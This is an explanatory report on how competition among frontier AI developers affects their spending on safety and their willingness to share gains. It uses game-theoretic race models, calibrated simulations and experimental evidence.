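# How competition among AI developers affects spending on safety and the sharing of gains

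## Why rivalry might make AI developers spend less on safety and share less

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In late 2026 the leading ones are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. All of them compete for customers, investment, specialist staff and chips, and their home governments care which country leads.

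A common worry in AI governance is that competition among AI developers makes their owners less willing to give up returns. Owners can give up returns for safety by putting money, computing power or time into lowering the risk that a model does harm. They can also share gains by passing profits, equity or other returns to people who are not the company's investors. Competition could make owners less willing to do one but not the other, and there are respectable reasons to think it sometimes makes them more willing to give up returns.

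### How close the race is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

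The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition and says the lead changed hands 17 times. That is a little too strong, because Epoch counts models, not companies. The two longest leads after GPT-4's were consecutive and both belonged to OpenAI models, o1-mini (96 days) and o1 (98 days), so OpenAI stayed on top for more than six months. Epoch also counts a new leader whenever the top score rises, however slightly. In its mid-2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, a difference well inside the margin of error.

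Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so those 0.29 points amount to about a week of progress. At that rate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 155.07, was about five months behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap between countries is wider. Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI never found the gap smaller than four months.

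Revenue is harder to compare because Anthropic books all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI books only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Russian-language report puts the quarter's operating losses at $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. The two companies account for 89 percent of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

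Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital projects in that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and only Microsoft still had positive cash flow, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $107 billion through its stock-market listing in November 2026 and a private placement, the largest such sum in history according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

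The index shows that rivals are close, but it doesn't measure how much money a developer would lose by delaying a release. The typical stay at the top is seven weeks, so seven weeks of extra testing could use up a developer's lead, but a lead that short is also worth less than a lead of a year. Revenue also depends on more than rank. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue largely because of its coding tools.

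### Two sacrifices with different timing

A developer pays for safety before anyone knows which company will win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, lists costs that include testing, data curation, research into social effects, products that perform worse because of safety limits, and lucrative products that a company declines to build. Delay may be the largest cost, because the first company to market can lock in customers who find it costly to switch and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals.

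Safety tests use chips that developers could otherwise use for training or for paying customers, and giving up those uses is a real sacrifice when computing is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion worth of computing at short notice, at well above the price of its long-term contracts. The German market report *Anthropic-IPO* gives this purchase as the main reason for the company's operating loss.

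Unlike spending on safety, a promise to share gains takes no chips or time away from training AI models. If a developer promises in 2026 to give away part of its 2035 profits, the promise can slow its work only indirectly, by making it harder to attract capital or staff.

Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion, so it can raise $10 billion for a training run by selling a tenth of itself. It then promises a fifth of all future profits to the public. If investors believe the promise, the shares are worth $80 billion, and the company must sell an eighth of itself to raise the same $10 billion. This makes the existing owners poorer, but it delays the training run only if they refuse to sell the larger stake or if investors put their money into a rival that has promised nothing.

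The same reasoning applies to employees who are partly paid in shares. Anthropic's listing was likely to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Staff with that much at stake have a reason to care about any promise that lowers the value of their shares, and a competitor can try to hire them away.

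How strong these effects are is an empirical question. Anthropic raised a record sum even though it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. That is some evidence against the idea that investors avoid public-spirited companies, but it is weak because the stated purpose does not oblige Anthropic to give away any particular amount.

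### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how rivalry can lower safety even when nobody wants that. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about. The first number in each cell is developer A's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
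| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both cut corners and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

With more rivals and more than two levels of care, the same logic leads to a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standard because the others might lower theirs, until every standard is lower than any company wanted. In Askell and colleagues' account, one company moves money from safety to speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own safety spending to recover their places. The companies may end up in the same order as before, but with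 riskier products.

If the 4 is lowered to 2.5 and everything else stays the same, A prefers to be careful when B is careful, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to cut corners when B does, since 2 is more than 1. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise. Mutual care is now stable once it exists, but so is mutual corner-cutting, and which one comes about depends on what each developer expects of the other.

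Askell and colleagues give a test for how confident A must be that B will be careful before care is A's better choice. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. Care then has an expected value of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and cutting corners has 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The first is larger when *p* is above two-thirds. With the original 4 in place of 2.5, the condition becomes 1 + 2*p* > 2 + 2*p*, which no value of *p* satisfies. Trust alone is therefore not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains by cutting corners even when it is certain that its rival will be careful.

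Repeated play can give developers a reason to stay careful. Suppose that they play the original game indefinitely, and that each responds to a single act of corner-cutting by cutting corners in every later round. A developer that cuts corners first gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. It does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least half as much as the round before. Askell and colleagues say more generally that repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. They add that very rapid progress in AI would weaken this effect, because a short race leaves few later rounds in which to punish corner-cutting.

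### What could make care pay

The 4 in the table is large only if a company can cut corners and keep the proceeds. In most industries it can't keep all of them, because customers avoid products with a bad safety record, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators fine them or ban the product. Askell and colleagues think these three pressures explain why drug makers, who also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

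They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a value in the game. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside means a better result when both companies are careful (the 3), and low exposure means a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone (the 1). Low advantage means a company gains less by cutting corners alone (the change from 4 to 2.5). Shared downside means a worse result for both when both cut corners (the 2).

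In the assurance game, moving any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the helpful direction lowers the trust a developer needs to cooperate from two-thirds to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these changes is enough to make a developer cooperate. It therefore matters a great deal which game describes AI development, and the paper does not settle that question.

The usual pressures to make products safe may be weaker for AI than for cars or medicines. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, and the developers themselves may not know. Regulators lack the same information, and companies can move to another country. Much of the harm would also be an externality, a cost that the decision-maker ignores because it falls on others. Faulty brakes injure pedestrians as well as drivers, and a serious AI accident could hurt many people who never bought the product. Liability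 only partly corrects this, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. It therefore has little financial reason to work harder to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it.

The argument depends on a first-mover advantage that may not exist. Askell and colleagues say that they are analysing the more pessimistic cases, and that companies that enter a market late often do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their analysis also reduces companies' choices to cooperating or defecting, whereas real companies choose how much to spend on safety, sometimes cut it without meaning to, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word. Formal race models do let each team choose its level of safety on a continuous scale.

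### Reasons to expect the opposite

A company without rivals has more profit to share. OpenAI lost about $1.09 on its operations for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it had no current profit to share. A company with a comfortable lead can also take its time, and Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed.

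A company without rivals may be able to give more, but it has less reason to please anyone. Askell and colleagues expect that a sole supplier would still have some market reasons to make its product safe, but weaker ones, because dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go. Engineers who dislike how their employer behaves also have more influence when another laboratory would hire them. In 2021, researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely. Their departure created a company with an explicit public purpose, but it also gave OpenAI its closest competitor, so the episode supports both sides of the argument about rivalry.

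It is less clear whether competition strengthens or weakens pressure from voters. A government can favour the better-behaved of several suppliers, but not if it depends on only one. But a monopoly is also more likely to attract regulators' attention, and may give generously to avoid regulation.

Competition also shares gains by lowering prices, without anyone having to agree to share them. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively to compete with Anthropic, which saves customers money. Askell and colleagues use a price war as their example of rivalry that hurts companies and helps the public. But people benefit in proportion to how much AI they buy, and a worker who loses a job to AI may buy very little.

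### Telling erosion from unwillingness

A developer might spend little on safety and share none of its gains because competition eroded its willingness to do more, or because its owners never wanted to. The two cases look the same from outside, but the preferences behind them differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer mutual care (a payoff of 3) to mutual corner-cutting (a payoff of 2). Owners who are simply unwilling have the opposite preference. They like it best when nobody has to be careful, so rivalry is not the cause of their behavior.

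The strongest evidence of an owner's motives is how the company responds to a rule that binds every competitor, because such a rule removes the fear of falling behind. An owner who would spend more on safety or share more if not for competition should welcome the rule, while an unwilling owner should resist it as much as a rule that applied to one company alone. Public support is not quite enough evidence, since a large company may back a rule that it expects to hurt smaller rivals more. Better evidence is what companies lobby for in private and whether they keep to the terms once others do. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development together are a test of this kind.

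Changes over time can also show whether competition reduces safety spending. If it does, a company should devote a larger share of its computing power to safety when its lead grows and a smaller share when a rival catches up. The share is a better measure than the total, because a company whose revenue has grown several times over can spend more on safety every year while giving it lower priority. But if models become more dangerous as the race tightens, the added danger would push the share up and hide the effect of competition.

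Evidence on whether competition discourages sharing gains has to come from how investors and staff respond to companies that promise to share. If those companies raise less money, get worse terms, or lose employees to rivals that promised nothing, then competition does penalize sharing. But owners cannot reasonably blame competitors for their own refusal to make such promises if making them would lose the company almost no capital or staff.

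## Three models of an AI race

Three formal models can show how a developer's safety depends on the size of its lead, the danger it expects, or the number of rivals it faces, which a game with only two choices cannot. In the oldest, from 2013, teams race once towards a single finish line. The other two, from autumn 2026, describe companies that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to go. None of the three is based on data about how real companies behave, but they are useful for showing which conditions make rivalry dangerous.

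### A race with one finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

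A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A purely commercial team can have high enmity without disliking its rivals if it would lose most of its business to the winner.

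In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by undercutting the leader if *s* − *D* is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

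The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because a safer win is worth more to it. But the follower gains by undercutting any safety level above *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. This is the safest stable outcome, but if the follower has already cut its own safety further, the leader may have to settle for a lower level, down to *D*.

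Suppose *D* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60 percent. The follower expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from second place and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from undercutting, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would expect 0.3 from second place and almost 0.4 from undercutting. Lowering *e* to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8 and reduces the probability of disaster to 20 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 while leaving *e* at 0.5 would have the same effect.

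Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability, since a laboratory may know exactly how much money and talent it has without knowing how hard the problem is. The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give when μ = 1. At that value, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

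| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.25 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 47% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row where the risk is above zero, and more teams increase it. With public information, more teams increase the risk because a crowded field usually has a close second, which forces the leader to cut its safety. With private information, more teams can lower the risk, because only teams with low capability take risks and the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are more teams. For example, if μ rises to 6 and *e* stays at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

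Ignorance is always safest in this model. Whether public or private information is riskier depends on the other values. Public information is safer in the table, but if μ is 3, two teams with *e* = 0.5 face a risk of 16 percent with public information and 8 percent with private.

### Sharing the prize

Enmity depends on how much worse it is to lose than to win, so sharing the winner's gains can reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this idea to firms that promise to donate much of any extremely large profit.

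Suppose that half the value of a safe win is a private prize, and the other half is a benefit both developers enjoy whoever wins, such as avoiding a disaster. A rival's safe win is then worth half as much as one's own, so *e* is 0.5. If both developers promise to give two-thirds of the prize to the public, and neither gets any satisfaction from the gift, the value of winning falls from 1 to 2/3, while the value of losing to a safe rival stays at 1/2. Losing is then worth three-quarters as much as winning, so *e* falls to 0.25. In the example with a lead of 0.2, this doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

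Paying the loser is a cheaper way to get the same reduction. If the winner gives two-sevenths of the prize to the other developer, *e* also falls to 0.25, because the payment makes winning less valuable and losing more valuable.

The effect of a promise depends on who makes it, because the follower's temptation to undercut the leader limits the leader's safety. If only the leader promises to give its prize to the public, the follower still gets a whole prize by winning and none by losing, so it is just as tempted. The follower would be less tempted if it made the promise itself, or if the leader promised to pay it. A developer that wants a safer race therefore has a reason to seek a promise from its rivals as well as make one.

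### When two companies would both slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race ends when one team wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead watch each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress.

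The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen at any time once the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not before. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, either stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them caused it, which gives both a selfish reason to be careful.

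A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when their capabilities rise by the same amount. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed *g* and stay on the threshold, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no danger. An income of 1 that grows at rate *x* has a present value of 1/(*r* − *x*), so pacing is worth

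1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ has the same effect on the present value as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. Cancelling *r* and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

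The worked example has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The condition then requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5. The hazard in the example is 0.9, so pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. These values illustrate the mathematics and do not correspond to real interest rates or anyone's estimate of the danger.

Both firms may prefer mutual pacing and still end up racing. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down can stay on the threshold until the rival catches up. This avoids the hazard for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress costs the firm β either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example.

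Together, the two cutoffs give three regions:

| Effective hazard in the example | Stable behavior |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle region is an assurance game. At 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows temporarily while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This tiny difference is enough to keep both firms racing if neither expects the other to stop.

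Below 0.5, the firms would jointly earn more by racing than by pacing, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. They race because their owners are unwilling to give up profits for safety, and competition is not the cause. The public might still want the firms to slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. If the owners also cared about harm to other people, the firms would pace at a lower hazard.

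The same formulas suggest that competition could increase restraint. Without a rival, β no longer matters, and a lone firm in the example gets 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5 by pacing and 1/(3 + 0.9 − 2), about 0.526, by racing. It would race at a hazard at which two competitors can agree to pace. The competitors gain less from speed because each one's progress reduces the other's profits. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss a monopolist. The result assumes that a monopolist would gain as much from its own progress as a competitor does, and that the two competitors expect restraint from each other.

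Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example fall to 0.2 and 0.4. More patient firms also have a stronger reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst danger comes late in a race. But if capability is already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait at a dangerous level, and the leader may prefer to keep racing and hold on to its lead.

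### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn late that a firm has broken an agreement to pace. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can race in secret for a time *L* before its rival sees anything. By then the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival cannot remove by racing in response.

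With the same values as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is stable only if the lag is at most about 0.61 time units, where one unit is the time in which two racing firms' profits would grow about 2.7-fold. At a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the point where both firms prefer to race, the lag can be at most about 0.09 units. If the effective hazard is at least 1, pacing is stable however long the lag.

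Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information usually increases the danger. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model makes only one choice after learning how close its rival is, whereas a team in the 2026 model can respond to what it sees, so the prospect of being caught deters cheating.

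AI developers release new systems every few months and can respond to each other, which favors the 2026 model. The 2013 model would fit better if AI research sped up so much that a single undetected sprint settled the outcome. Even in the 2026 model, transparency does not help if the hazard is so low that both firms would rather race.

### How much speed comes from competing for the prize

A developer may go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it would not bear all the harm from a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

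Each developer devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. But it also keeps a dangerous model in use for longer at each level. In most of Gan's calculations, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to danger.

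Developers compete for market leadership. Each developer's business has some value if there is no catastrophe, and the one that becomes the leader gets an additional prize. In the baseline, which has three developers, the prize makes up half the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

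Gan calls the other force the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, but each company considers only the loss to itself when it decides how fast to go. This would make developers go too fast even if a lottery decided which of them won the prize.

Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that a developer requires before it will delay another month. If one decision covered the whole industry, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, which is the discount rate. The hazard externality adds 0.50 percentage points and competition for the prize adds 7.5. A racing developer therefore requires about 8.3 percent, 33 times the industry-wide hurdle.

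| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor, here set to maximize the developers' joint payoff. Catastrophe is 69 percentage points more likely under racing than under the common rule. Removing the competition for the prize eliminates 63 of those points (91 percent).

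That figure depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each developer take into account all the danger it creates, the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The prize's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

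### What one developer or an audit can achieve

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. If the developer cuts its share only to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent.

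Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each developer would gain as much as before by arriving early, and the race does not slow.

Audits could still lower the risk if they led to more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing developers then put all their remaining computing into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. If safety research becomes more productive instead, developers race faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

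The conclusion about the Accord follows almost directly from the structure of Gan's model, because developers choose a research share once and cannot respond to what auditors find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators can make pacing stable by revealing a company's internal progress to its rivals. The Accord might therefore help more than Gan predicts if rivals learned the audit results, but Gan points out that the Accord does not require companies to publish them.

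Publishing research has a much larger effect in Gan's model. If every developer released each discovery about capabilities immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Delaying publication would restore part of the head start, and keeping research private would restore part of the incentive to race. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

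### What Gan's numbers assume

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are judgments about a hypothetical future. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research, and sets the strength of the competition to produce that share. The prize plays a large role partly because of this choice, since the discount rate and the hazard externality together are too weak to explain very fast development.

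Competition for the prize matters less if the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Competition for the prize then explains 69 percent of the difference if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is on average the more important cause.

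The calibration fails if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 percent, because the danger is then so small that developers would spend more than half their computing on research even if speed did not help them win the prize. This is a serious limit, since surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. But the survey figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is loose.

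There are three other cases in which no strength of competition makes half an acceptable research share for racing developers:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.
- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones.

However, if Gan keeps the baseline strength of competition and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, developers race even harder and spend 95 percent of their computing power on research, the most the model allows.

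The 69-month figure for the common rule also calls for caution. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and lose only 3 percent a year by waiting, which helps explain why they would agree to stop almost all research. Counting the benefits of better AI to customers would favor a shorter delay, while counting the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else would favor a longer one.

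### A smaller prize or a flat share of profits

Sharing the prize slows the race in Gan's model too. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter, and everything else stays the same, developers cut their research share from 50 to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. The prize would shrink that much if the winner gave two-thirds of it to people outside the industry, or if the three developers divided half of it equally among themselves.

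A promise to share profits makes the race safer only if it takes a larger share from the winner than from the losers. The promise in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* does this by applying only to extremely large profits. If every developer instead gave away a fifth of all its profits, whether it won or lost, each outcome would be worth a fifth less and the relative reward for winning would be unchanged. No developer in Gan's model and neither firm in Fudenberg and Koh's would then change its speed.

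A flat share does not make the race more dangerous either. In these models, a developer could therefore promise the public a flat share of its gains without spending less on safety or falling behind. But none of the three models includes investors or employees, so they cannot be used to estimate how much capital or staff a developer would lose by making that promise.

### Does adding rivals make the race more dangerous?

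Gan finds that adding developers raises the risk of catastrophe, at least when there are only a few. In the model, two racing developers each spend 11 percent of their computing on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five developers, the research share is 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. These figures assume that an additional developer does not by itself add danger at a given research share. If each developer does add its own fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down somewhat as more of them enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

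*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new developer in Gan's model has its own computing power. Each firm splits its part of the pool between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger fraction of the pool goes to speed, and AI is more dangerous when it arrives.

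They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Firms in this position would have a selfish reason to support a rule that slowed all of them.

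In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AI safer because developers spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

The models differ more on whether one company's caution spreads. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down when a company credibly promises caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize relative to the business each developer keeps without it. With three developers, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times as large as that business and speed up if it is less than three times as large. Gan's baseline is exactly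 three times, so only a large slowdown affects rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, the response depends on what the firms expect of each other.

### When customers pay for safety

All the race models assume that safety work slows developers down and that the main danger is a disaster that harms everyone. But competition can increase spending on safety when a company bears the cost of its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation.

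An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take business from its competitors. It does not take their losses into account, so it invests more in safety than would maximize the agencies' combined profits. For example, suppose that the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and that doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two agencies would each want about 15 percent more safety investment than would maximize the industry's profits, and five would each want about 53 percent more.

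More competition does not always produce more safety, because it also reduces each agency's sales and therefore its savings from preventing accidents. In the same example, each agency wants about 17 percent less safety investment when there are five agencies than when there are two. This can change if the AI provider does most of the safety work, because its investment benefits all its customers and so becomes more worthwhile as their number grows.

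The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it is of little use for understanding rivalry between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

Tsoy and the race models therefore differ mostly in the kind of harm they cover. Competition can make companies spend more to prevent accidents that customers notice and the company must pay for. It is more likely to make them spend less on preventing a rare disaster that would harm everyone. A developer could face both pressures at once, and no one could tell from its total safety budget which was stronger.

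## Measured effects of competition on safety and giving

Theoretical models can show how rivalry might lower safety, but evidence is needed to establish whether it does. Researchers have looked for the effect in online experiments, where participants play for a few pounds, and in older industries such as car inspection and air travel, where the stakes are real but nobody randomly assigned companies to compete. None of these studies observed AI developers, so their relevance depends on how closely each setting resembles AI development.

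### An AI race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth two pence:

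| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

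Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and, barring a setback, collects 110.4 units. Even in the 90 percent version, one Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. If both players always choose Unsafe, they tie again, and each expects about 61 units in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. In the last two versions, that is much less than the 59 units each would get if both always chose Safe.

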